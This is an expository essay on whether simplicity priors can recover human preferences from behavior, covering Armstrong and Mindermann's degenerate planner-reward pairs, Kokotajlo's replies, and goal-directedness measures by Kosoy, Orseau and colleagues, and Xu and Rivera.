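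### Reversing the planner and the reward

Proposition 8 applies directly to the sensible pair, without the conjecture. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we reverse the reward function as well, the two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed pair is therefore compatible with the same policy. Its complexity differs from the original pair's by at most c bits, because adding minus signs turns either pair into the other.

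One explanation is that Ann likes tea better but grabs the nearest jar when she is tired. In the reversed version, she likes coffee better, deliberately picks the drink she likes less when she is rested, and still grabs the nearest jar when she is tired. If the reversed version is right, the friend who wants to please her on a morning when she is rested should bring coffee instead of tea.

The minus signs don't necessarily make the reversed pair longer. Engineers often write problems with penalties to minimize instead of rewards to maximize, and neither convention is generally shorter. A program that picks the smallest number, together with a table of penalties, can describe a sensible person. If we relabel the penalties as rewards, the same program and table describe someone who always seeks the worst outcome, so the length of the code can't show which label is right.

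R and −R are also the two reward functions in the proof of the regret bound. If the friend considered them equally likely, every drink would have an expected value of zero, and the friend would have no reason to serve one rather than another.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that one everyday observation is enough to reject the reversed reward. Someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich evidently didn't want to get hurt. Armstrong agrees that we can easily reject any particular reward function, including the degenerate ones, by adding an assumption, for example that people aren't always anti-rational. But a huge number of other reward functions remain, and Armstrong expects many of them to be simpler than the right one.

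*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the paper as showing that simplicity biases are insufficient in general to recover an agent's true preferences. This is fair if it means that simplicity offers no guarantee, but the simplest pair could still be right. The method proposed in *Supervised Reward Inference* also uses behavior on tasks whose rewards are known. For example, if we know that Ann wants to win a game and she usually makes good moves, we can rule out a planner that always aims for the worst outcome. But by Theorem 1, her moves alone can't establish that she wants to win.

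### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity may be the wrong measure of simplicity. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other techniques that machine learning researchers use to favor simple models. Shah still takes the argument as a sign that those techniques would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann consider several alternatives to Kolmogorov complexity in an appendix.

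One alternative is to count running time as well as length. The greedy pair looks inefficient, because the greedy planner checks the reward of every action, and each check runs the whole policy again. With a thousand possible actions, it does about a thousand times as much work as the policy alone. Two measures would penalize this. If l is the total length of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and t is the time they take to produce an action, the measures are

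Kt = l + log t  and  KT = l + t.

The indifferent pair avoids both penalties. Its planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy, so it takes hardly any longer than the policy does. The simplest sensible pair can't do much better, because running that pair is also a way to compute the policy.

The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need an extra assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann introduce in Proposition 10, that the planner can read the reward function's source code as well as evaluate the function. The planner can then check whether the code has the form "run this policy and give 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs the policy once and takes that action. Otherwise it compares the actions as usual. It makes the same choices as the ordinary greedy planner but takes less time on the copying reward.

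It is debatable whether a planner that reads code is a fair model of a person. If it isn't, the KT measure could heavily penalize the greedy pair, but the Kt measure would make little difference because it adds only about ten bits for a thousandfold increase in running time.

Another proposal is to penalize only the reward function's complexity, on the grounds that people want simple things but pursue them in complicated ways. This favors the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero everywhere. Penalizing only the planner's complexity favors the greedy pair, whose planner is a single short search. Either penalty still allows the other part to be contrived to fit the behavior.

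One could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each has one trivial part. But it is easy to get around this requirement by mixing degenerate pairs. For Ann, the planner could return tea when she is rested, regardless of the reward, and act greedily when she is tired. The reward would be 1 for coffee when she is tired and 0 otherwise. With more states, one can divide them by any simple rule, putting as much of the policy into each part as needed to meet the requirement.

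Armstrong and Mindermann admit that such a mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement. They see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler, though they don't prove that it isn't. Their better objection is that the only reason to impose the requirement is to avoid their result. People might well have simple desires and complicated biases, in which case the requirement would rule out the correct pair.

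One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed judging the planner by how well it works, and so looking for a simple reward function that the person pursues effectively. The commenter then noticed that this tends to pick out means instead of ends. A person who earns money to support a family would seem to want money for its own sake. Someone replied that if human actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, an observer who assumes that people are good at getting what they want would have to conclude that they want that future.

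A comment on the LessWrong post *reward learning summary* suggests an "evolutionary prior", which tests each planner on randomly chosen reward functions, most of them simple, and favors those that earn the most reward on average. The idea is that planners that generally achieve their goals are more likely to exist. The indifferent planner would do badly because it ignores the reward function, and the anti-greedy planner would usually do even worse. But a perfectly rational planner would score highest, and it can produce Ann's policy from the copying reward, or from a reward of zero if it breaks ties in favor of whatever Ann does.

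## Is the sensible explanation more complex than the contrived ones?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a sensible planner-reward pair for a human is considerably more complex, in any reasonable programming language, than the simplest pair that fits the same behavior. If they are right, a simplicity prior would favor a degenerate pair or some other wrong one.

The main argument that the sensible explanation is more complex is that human bias takes a great deal of information to specify. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases, and the explanation has to distinguish all of them from ordinary tastes. Armstrong contrasts anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen affects what they will pay, with paying more for chocolate that tastes better. A recent experience raises the price in both cases, but only anchoring is a bias, so the explanation has to specify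 that people care about taste and not about stray numbers.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as a bias. One of Ann's friends might call her coffee a slip, while another might think it's a good way to wake up. They also point out that nobody has yet found a simple way to divide human behavior into goals and mistakes.

The sensible explanation still feels simple, and Armstrong thinks this is because people have a theory of mind, an ability to work out what others want and believe. People use this ability without effort, but programmers find it very hard to write down. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do easily, such as walking or recognizing a face, are often the hardest to program.

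### Complex compared with what?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these grounds show only that the sensible pair is complex, while the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program that generates the same behavior. Human behavior comes from a large, messy brain in a varied environment, so that program must be long too. If the sensible pair takes a million bits, its length counts against it only if another program produces the same behavior in fewer bits, such as 900,000.

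The second possibility, which Kokotajlo calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the person's policy. This is consistent with what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about degenerate pairs. A policy-copying reward has to include the policy, and if the hypothesis is true, the shortest way to write the policy is to write the sensible planner and reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. The greedy pair would then consist of the sensible pair plus some extra code, so a search through programs in order of length would find the sensible pair first.

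This reply seems right about the three grounds. Disagreement about bias doesn't support the conjecture much either. If Ann's friends defend 16 different accounts of her mistakes, specifying one takes only four bits. People have also failed to find short programs for many things that may have them.

### The cost of describing biases

Armstrong argues that a sensible pair contains more than the policy, because it also specifies when the person is making a mistake. He restated the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where a reader objected that human behavior itself contains a lot of information. The reply was that "people are always rational and do what they want" explains all human behavior and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But that explanation also has to specify what people want on every occasion, which amounts to their whole policy.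 If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the shortest way to specify those wants already includes their biases.

Armstrong compares the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, which stands for the policy, and a blank page. Another unpacks into the same picture and a second, detailed one, which stands for the account of the person's biases. The file with two pictures must be larger if the pictures are at least partly independent. If the second picture were a mirror image of the first, it would add almost nothing to the file.

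Kokotajlo objects that having more information doesn't always make something more complex. The phrase "20 digits of 9s" is shorter than the number it describes, even though it also shows how to spell "digits". Armstrong replies that one can calculate the biases from any planner-reward pair, however it is written, so he isn't counting accidents of how someone wrote a program.

An early version of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument makes that calculation explicit. For each state s, they compare the reward for what the person does with the highest immediate reward available:

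b(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a).

The function b is the immediate reward of the chosen action minus the highest immediate reward available. It is 0 in every state for the indifferent and greedy pairs and −1 in every state for the anti-greedy pair, so it is very short to describe in all three cases. For a real person, b would vary across an enormous number of situations. If Ann always likes tea better than coffee by 1 but grabs coffee when she is tired, b is 0 on rested mornings and −1 on tired ones. But b measures more than bias. If Ben likes coffee better by 0.7 but often drinks tea to protect his sleep, b is −0.7 on those mornings even though his choice is sensible.

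Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, present a theorem that shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. Write K(y | x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. Up to a constant,

K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | the shortest program for π).

A sensible pair yields both π and b, so it can't be much shorter than the left-hand side. The degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than K(π). The sensible pair must therefore be longer than K(π) by at least roughly the last term.

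If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, that term is small, because the shortest program for π already contains the planner and the reward function, which are enough to calculate b. The early version of the argument assumed that the term was larger than five times a certain constant. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission called this a strong, unjustified assumption, but found their later explanation convincing. Another reviewer complained that they made strong claims about human behavior without any evidence from humans doing a task. Kokotajlo objects that the assumption begs the question by ruling out his hypothesis from the start.

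Armstrong concedes that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases. But he thinks someone needs to give a reason to believe there is one, and he takes nobody having found one as evidence that it doesn't exist.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a method can be simple to describe but impossible to carry out. Grünwald and Vitányi show that anyone who has an object and knows its complexity can recover its shortest program by running all the programs of that length in parallel until one outputs the object. If the shortest program for a person's policy were a million bits long, specifying that length would take only a few dozen bits, but there would be 2^1,000,000 programs to run, a number with about 300,000 digits. If the sensible pair were the shortest program, this search would eventually find it, but would take far too long for anyone to have seen the result.

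### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Kokotajlo also thinks that if the argument defeated Occam's razor for preferences, it would do the same for physics. Let E be everything that ever happens, C the initial conditions of the universe and L its laws, so that L(C) = E. Someone could instead propose that the universe began empty and its only law is "E happens", or that the initial conditions contain all of E and the laws do nothing. Both pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that produces E. The true laws and initial conditions are also complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them.

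Armstrong replies that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to working out a person's policy. With unlimited data and computing power, their work would be done. But an observer who knew everything Ann would ever do would still have to decide which of her drinks were mistakes.

Kokotajlo points out that physicists also need to know what would have happened in other circumstances. They can work out what would have followed if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet by changing the conditions and applying the same laws again. The law "E happens" gives the same history whatever the conditions, so it implies that posting the codes would have been harmless. A physicist who used this law would get a disastrously wrong answer, much like a helper who used the wrong reward function.

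Another reader of Kokotajlo's reply noticed a more important difference between the laws of physics and Ann's planner. The laws of physics turn each moment into the next, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of them acting on different conditions. Ann's planner turns a reward function into a policy, and an observer sees only one policy. To test the planner in the same way, the observer would have to watch it work on other reward functions.

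The physics analogy therefore rebuts the three grounds, since an explanation can be complicated and undiscovered and still be the simplest. But it gives no reason to believe that the sensible pair is the simplest. We have good evidence that the universe follows laws, but much less evidence that a planner and a reward function produce human behavior.

### People may not contain a reward function

Shah's main doubt is that the sensible explanation may be more complex than the contrived ones. If dividing physics into laws and conditions lets us answer questions about other circumstances, he expects this is because physics really works by some simple law. But he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximize. If they don't, the shortest program that produces their behavior probably doesn't contain one, and the sensible explanation would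 have to add it.

Kokotajlo largely agrees. He argues that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't ruled out his hypothesis, but he suspects it is false. He expects better theories of the brain to describe many interacting parts, with no obvious line between goals and the machinery for pursuing them. People would then have to argue about which parts a helper should serve and which it should try to improve on.

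The shortest program might also have nothing to do with brains. Kokotajlo imagines a universe with very simple laws whose inhabitants simulate ours and then write out his policy in giant flaming letters. A program that runs that universe until the letters appear and then reads them could be shorter than any program that actually describes him. It would take an extremely long time to run, which is one reason he prefers a prior that also penalizes running time.

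Shah's doubt supports the conjecture better than the three original grounds do, because it is a reason to think that something other than the sensible pair generates human behavior, though the doubt is still a guess about how people work.

### What ten bits are worth

Shah's second argument doesn't depend on what is in people's heads. If N different pairs are all about as complex as the right one, he says, the right one has about a 1/N chance of being the simplest. With a thousand such pairs, using Occam's razor would almost certainly lead to a wrong one.

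This would follow if the order of the pairs were random. Kokotajlo replies that many rivals are the original theory with a twist added, which makes them longer. For example, someone might propose that Ann likes tea better but will prefer coffee on her hundredth birthday, when she will drink tea by mistake. The extra preference and the extra mistake cancel out, so the pair fits her policy, but both take additional code.

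Under a simplicity prior, small differences in length have a large effect on probability. A pair that is ten bits shorter than another is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, and ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text. Two programs of about a million bits that differ by ten bits therefore have very different probabilities, even though their complexities are within a thousandth of a percent of each other and most people would call them comparable.

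The number of rivals also matters, because 1,024 rivals that are each ten bits longer than the sensible pair together have as much weight as it does. But *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) explains that the weights 2^−K can serve as probabilities because no program in the language is the beginning of another. The weights therefore add up to at most 1. If we write each twist in a code where no codeword is the beginning of another and attach it to the original program, the twisted versions together have at most the weight of the original.

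Kokotajlo's reply therefore works against rivals built from the sensible pair, but not against ones that can be written more briefly from scratch. Nobody knows how many of those exist. Changing the programming language may also erase a ten-bit lead, since by Kolmogorov's estimate description lengths can differ by hundreds of bits even between reasonable languages.

### The same predictions and opposite advice

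In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favor either theory, so their relative probability stays what it was in the prior. This doesn't matter for physics, because physicists can make the same predictions with both. One reader of the post noted, however, that someone who cares about angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed.

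Observing behavior also can't change the relative odds of pairs that fit the same policy, but a helper can't ignore the difference between them. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. The person might prefer not to drink coffee but be unable to wake up without it, or might be happier on heroin and be making a mistake by not trying it. With suitable planners, both explanations predict the same behavior without assuming that people are perfectly rational, but a machine acting on the second would supply heroin.

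Suppose Ann is rested one morning and her friend is making her a drink. Under the sensible pair, tea is better for her by 1, and under the reversed pair, coffee is better by 1. If these are the only possibilities, the friend's expected gain from making tea depends on the difference in length between the two pairs.

| Length of the sensible pair | Odds in its favor | Expected gain from making tea |
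|---|---|---|
| 10 bits shorter | 1,024 to 1 | +0.998 |
| 3 bits shorter | 8 to 1 | +0.78 |
| 1 bit shorter | 2 to 1 | +0.33 |
| Equal | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10 bits longer | 1 to 1,024 | −0.998 |

If the sensible explanation were simpler by ten bits, that would be enough for the friend. If the rewards had no upper limit, though, even a very unlikely explanation could determine the choice. With odds of 1,024 to 1 against it, an explanation under which coffee was better by 2,000 would still outweigh one under which tea was better by 1. Armstrong and Mindermann compare a similar problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that a large enough reward makes it worth believing in God even if God probably doesn't exist.

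Kokotajlo thinks that if Occam's razor can't separate a pair from its reversal, it must fail everywhere, because one can invert two parts of any theory so that the changes cancel. Armstrong answers that the razor does work elsewhere, so preferences must be different. For example, if physicists swapped "positive" and "negative" electric charge throughout their textbooks, every prediction and the length of the equations would stay the same, so they don't need the razor to choose between the two versions. With preferences the choice matters, because Ann's friend has to choose between tea and coffee.

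This problem would remain even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis were true. The sensible pair could be the shortest and still tie with its reversal, since the same code can describe someone who seeks rewards or someone who seeks penalties. Armstrong's argument from reversal is therefore stronger than Conjecture 9, and Kokotajlo's defense of simple explanations doesn't rebut it.

### What evidence would settle the conjecture?

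Nobody can settle the conjecture by calculating the complexities. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no program can compute the complexity of every object, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. The length of any known program that produces an object is an upper limit on the object's complexity, but there may always be a shorter program.

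Researchers could still compare the shortest programs they have by adding the length of each model of human behavior to the number of bits needed to correct its errors. If models with separate goals and biases consistently had lower totals than models without them, across many people and many kinds of choices, Kokotajlo's hypothesis would become more plausible. Shah's doubt would become more plausible if the best models had no part that looked like a reward function.

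Even a clear result wouldn't show that the shorter explanation was the true one. Kokotajlo gives the case of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives publicly and chooses ineffective charities. We can suppose that this person does care and add a separate excuse for each failing, or that they want to be seen as caring, which explains all three. Kokotajlo is inclined to accept the simpler explanation. But it would be wrong about people who do care about the poor and are also forgetful, vain and bad at choosing charities.

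## Can a utility function be rejected for being as complex as the behavior?

An observer can also compare the complexity of a proposed goal with that of the behavior it is supposed to explain. A page or two is enough to explain the rules of chess and what counts as winning, but nobody could describe everything a strong player does in so little space. If the proposed goal is instead to play exactly the moves the player plays, describing it takes as long as listing the moves. Vanessa Kosoy has turned this difference into a test, which a goal passes only if it is much simpler than any policy that serves it as well as the agent does.

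### Goal-directed intelligence

In Kosoy's first version of the test, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that, for every policy π′,

if E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π], then C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

E[U | π] is the expected utility of following π if ζ correctly describes how the world responds to actions. The condition therefore covers every policy π′ that would serve the goal at least as well as the agent's own. C measures complexity in bits. ζ₀ is a standard prior that favors simple environments, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ζ departs from it. g is what remains of the policy's complexity after subtracting the bits for the goal and the beliefs.

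Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to describe winning at chess, and the shortest program that plays as well as a certain master is a million bits long. If the master's beliefs are the standard ones, D is 0 and g is 995,000.

C has to include more than the length of a program. A program that searches every line of play to the end would play chess perfectly and is only slightly longer than the rules, but it would not finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. Kosoy therefore also counts the time and memory a program needs to prepare itself and to run. She takes the logarithm of the times, so that searching for an answer adds about as much to C as storing it. Storing an n-bit answer takes n bits, and trying all 2ⁿ candidates takes about 2ⁿ steps, whose logarithm (base 2) is n. She leaves open how much weight each resource should have.

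The policy-copying reward fails the test. A commenter objected that it fits any policy and is only a few bits longer than the policy itself. Kosoy replied that it fails because of that length, which makes C(U) about equal to C(π). The agent's own policy is one of those that serve the goal, so g can't be much above 0. The commenter then pointed out that no policy could be much more complex than its copying reward. Kosoy agreed, but a policy may be far more complex than some other reward function that it serves well, and her test selects that function.

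A constant reward fails the test because an agent can maximize it by staying still. Ann's preferences also fail, at least if we judge only by her choice of drinks. "Tea when rested, coffee when tired" is already a very short policy, so no goal could be much shorter. The test can't distinguish her sensible preferences from the contrived ones because her behavior is too simple.

### Better than a random policy

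Kosoy later turned the test into a rule for assigning probabilities to goals. *PreDCA*, an overview of her plan for an AI that would identify its user and pursue that user's goals, gives the rule as

Pr(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / P(a random policy does at least as well on U as the agent).

The numerator is the simplicity prior. The denominator is small when the agent achieves something that few policies would achieve. The overview's example is a table, which is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. A utility function that rewards being that exact table would have to describe it completely, so the numerator is tiny.

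The result depends heavily on what "a random policy" means. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions at each of 1,000 steps. Its policy has a program of 200 bits, and its goal takes 50 bits to describe. If random policies choose every action with equal probability, each step has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the agent, which is worth two bits. The chance of matching all 1,000 steps is 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Doing as well on the goal is easier, because different actions can lead to the same result. Say that its probability is 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. The scores are then

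- copying the policy: 2⁻²⁰⁰ / 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁸⁰⁰
- the goal: 2⁻⁵⁰ / 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ = 2¹⁴⁵⁰

The rule favors the contrived utility function by a factor of 2³⁵⁰. The agent's behavior is regular enough to be described in 200 bits, but random policies almost never have any regularity, so the rule treats the copying reward as having predicted 2,000 bits.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) recommends a simplicity prior for the random policies as well. A random policy then has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰ of matching the agent, and the score for copying falls to about 1. If no program shorter than the agent's does as well on the goal, the goal scores 2⁻⁵⁰ / 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2¹⁵⁰.

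But "maximize U" is itself a program. If a general search routine takes 20 bits and U takes 50, the whole program takes 70, and a random policy does as well as the agent with a probability of at least 2⁻⁷⁰. The goal's score is then at most 2²⁰, however impressive the agent is. Counting running time toward a program's complexity prevents this. To find a policy as good as the agent's, the search might have to try all 2²⁰⁰ programs as long as the agent's, which adds 200 bits to its complexity and makes it more complex than the agent's own program. If time counted half as much, the search's complexity would be 170 bits and the goal would score 2¹²⁰.

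| Utility function | Length in bits | Score with uniform random policies | Score with a simplicity prior, time free | Score with a simplicity prior, time charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the policy | 200 | 2¹⁸⁰⁰ | about 1 | about 1 |
| The goal | 50 | 2¹⁴⁵⁰ | at most 2²⁰ | 2¹⁵⁰ |
| The opposite of the goal | 50 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| The same utility for everything | 5 | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁵ |

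The rule also rejects the opposite of the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity alone can't do this. Nearly every random policy is worse than the agent at pursuing the goal, and so better at pursuing its opposite. But this works only because the rule assumes that agents are better than chance at getting what they want. It would infer the wrong goal for the person in Rubinstein and Salant's example who always picks the option that satisfies their desires least.

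### Short programs for hard tasks

Kosoy's most recent measure is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which she describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023):

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

Here M is a programming language, and its simplicity prior represents the agent's beliefs about the world. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on U according to those beliefs. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the utility function and the language.

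Penalizing the language's complexity deals with contrived beliefs better than the first definition did. Suppose the twitching robot has a random list of a million twitches. It is 95 percent sure that departing from the list will permanently drain its battery, and otherwise believes what ζ₀ implies. D is then at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, however long the list is. Wanting a charged battery is also simple, so the first definition would give the robot a score of more than a million. In ADAM, a language that assigns the robot's fear a high probability must contain the list, which is as complex as the policy.

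Changing the language used to measure K changes g by at most a constant. For any computable policy π, g is at most about K(π), so Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment, has an infinite g because no computable policy does as well.

But ADAM counts only length, so powerful agents that search explicitly can get low scores. A commenter on Kosoy's agenda considers a program that approximates AIXI for some goal, with a number n that sets how thorough the approximation is. Its length is roughly

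K(goal) + K(n) + a constant for the search routine.

Ten bits might be enough to describe an n far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. Adding a 50-bit goal and a 20-bit search routine would bring the whole program to 80 bits. It would pursue its goal with almost unlimited thoroughness but score at most 30 for that goal. The commenter thinks other goals usually wouldn't raise the score much, but doesn't prove this. Kosoy accepts the objection and regards this version of ADAM as a toy model. A realistic version would penalize computing time, as her first definition did.

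*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a "telos margin" that has the same weakness. The margin is the complexity of an agent's behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that fits the agent. If many policies satisfy a utility function, its complexity also includes the bits needed to pick out the agent's policy from the rest. A utility function that assigns 0 to everything therefore counts as nearly as complex as the behavior, because it excludes no policies.

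The post contrasts an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips with a pocket calculator. The AI can respond to many obstacles in complicated ways, but its goal takes only a few lines to write. The calculator's only plausible goal is to give the right answer to each input, which is as complex as its behavior. But if complexity means program length, the behavior of an AI that simply searched for the plan that yields the most paperclips would also be only slightly more complex than its goal.

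### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg test a similar comparison on actual paths. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physics and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A device explanation maps the system's inputs directly to outputs, while an agent explanation gives a goal that the system pursues, perhaps with mistakes. They assign each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half, then use Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities based on the observed path.

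A system can count as an agent without planning. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, can choose strong Go moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while the goal description, "it wants to win", is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

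In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. It can be modeled as an agent that wants one of the balloons, or as a device that chooses each move according to its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these two inputs and four possible moves for each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different devices.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
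|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it ends at a balloon that is hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would probably not get there.

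On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns around and goes to a different one. The device explanation is favored by about a trillion to one if the triangle can have only one goal, but the agent explanation is favored by about 700 trillion to one if the goal can change.

A goal that changes at a certain step is much like a calendar preference, and Orseau and colleagues allow it but give it a lower prior probability. In their model, the probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), and the new goal could be any of the four. Switching at step 20 therefore lowers the explanation's prior probability by a factor of about 21 × 4 = 84. One switch can easily make up for this if it explains a long stretch of purposeful movement, but a new goal at every step would lower the prior probability by far more than the better fit could offset.

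The experiments can't show whether the method rejects contrived goals, because the observer considers only four sensible ones. Orseau and colleagues also discuss the general case, in which the goal or the device can be any program. If computing time isn't penalized, an agent can always be described as a device with little added complexity, since the device can include a program that works out what the agent would do. But if devices are penalized for computing time and agents aren't penalized for computing their optimal policy, everything may look like an agent, provided every device can be rewritten as one.

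They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on a goal's length, which changes the prior weight of an l-bit goal from 2^−l to 2^−2l. In the example with 1,000 steps, this lowers the prior weight of the copying reward from 2⁻²⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, and that of the goal from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The larger penalty makes the observer less likely to infer the copying reward, but nothing in the theory requires exactly doubling it, so the observer has to decide how much simpler than the behavior a goal must be.

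### Counting the reward functions that fit

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for many more than others. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use this difference to avoid calculating complexity. They generate policies either by choosing actions at random or by choosing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way.

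To estimate this ratio, they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from random reward functions and from random actions. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p). At a probability of 90 percent, the policy is nine times as likely to come from a random reward function as from random actions.

A third way of generating policies uses sparse reward functions, which give rewards for only some of the transitions between states. Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a substitute for simplicity, to avoid "convoluted, degenerate reward functions". A reward function that copies a policy has to give rewards in every state, while one for reaching a particular place can be zero almost everywhere. But sparsity is not the same as simplicity: "one point for every step north" is simple and rewards many transitions, while a reward for a single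 arbitrary transition in a huge world is sparse but may take many bits to specify.

They tested the method on 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The classifier could distinguish optimal policies from random ones, mainly by checking whether the policy stayed in the same state forever. It could not adequately distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, the comparison that matters most for contrived rewards. In less structured worlds, even telling optimal policies from random ones became difficult. When they solved one such world for 10,000 random reward functions, no policy came up more than three times, and making the rewards sparser didn't change this.

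They had more success with the language model Llama 2. They trained versions of it with feedback on one, ten or all of the tokens (short pieces of text) in each example. A classifier using the models' internal activations correctly ordered the three kinds by how sparse their feedback was, even for models trained on a different set of math problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a detectable trace in a model, but a model trained with feedback on one token per example doesn't necessarily have a simpler goal than one trained with feedback on all of them.

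### Proving that nothing simpler would do

Like Kolmogorov complexity, Kosoy's measures cannot be calculated exactly, and the uncertainty is worse for the policy than for the goal. Writing a goal down in 50 bits is enough to show that it is simple. But to show that the goal passes the test, an observer must also prove that no simple policy serves it equally well, and there is no general method for doing that.

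A goal could therefore fail because of a new discovery, even if the agent hadn't changed. If someone found a fast 60-bit program that did as well as the agent on the 50-bit goal, the goal's score would fall from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰. ADAM also raises the problem of having to search every utility function and every programming language, which Xu and Rivera give as a reason for using sparsity instead.

Some later work makes measurement easier by fixing the goal in advance. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) criticizes AIXI for ignoring computation, and therefore the computation an agent saves by reusing earlier results. It measures complexity as the length of the shortest additional input that lets a system reach a required level of performance within a fixed limit on work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the routes that language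 models take through grids with the best routes to a given target. The models' routes were further from optimal on grids that were larger or had more obstacles. Both approaches use measurable quantities of computation or ability, but an observer who doesn't yet know the goal can't use them to find it.

Goals that the agent can't reach cause a different problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse on a grid without cheese, where walking at random looks the same as searching for cheese. The paper concludes that behavioral definitions are too permissive unless qualified. Kosoy's rule is instead too strict in this case. Every policy yields the same amount of cheese, so the denominator is 1 and the mouse's search adds nothing to the goal's prior probability. Under this rule, a person's behavior would likewise be no evidence that they wanted world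 peace if nothing they could do would affect it.

### Cheap exceptions and paths not taken

The copying reward is an extreme case, because it consists of nothing but exceptions. A less contrived utility function could add a single exception to a sensible goal. For example, a player could want to win at chess on every day except March 3, 2050, and want to lose on that day. In the example with 1,000 steps, suppose that an exception for a date outside the record takes 10 bits. The goal with the exception then has 60 bits and scores 2¹⁴⁰, which is about a thousand times lower than the score without it but far higher than the score for copying. The goal is also much simpler than the policy, so it passes the test. The score penalizes the exception only for its length, as an ordinary simplicity prior would.

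Kosoy hoped to prove that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals. Her first conjecture states that if a policy scores highly enough for two different combinations of goal and beliefs, the best policy for one combination must be nearly the best for the other. She presented this as opposing Armstrong's claim that behavior alone can't reveal preferences. She later said she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might work.

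A commenter pointed out that even a correct version wouldn't identify the utility function, since two functions could still recommend the same behavior. Kosoy replied that this isn't necessary, because a helper needs to act in a way that serves the person's goal, and any utility function that leads to the right actions will do.

The 2023 agenda contains a stricter conjecture about agents that are perfectly optimal and whose beliefs the observer knows. If the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then around any possible history, one should be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This conjecture is also false as stated. Suppose the agent never takes a certain action. If the utility of everything that might follow that action is changed to 0, the lowest possible value, the same policy remains optimal. Kosoy agreed with this counterexample and suggested repairs.

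This is the earlier problem of states that an agent never visits, and it can mislead a helper. If a person avoids a road only because it is slightly longer than another, a helper who concludes that the road leads to disaster might spend a lot of money to close it.

### Mistakes that look like tastes

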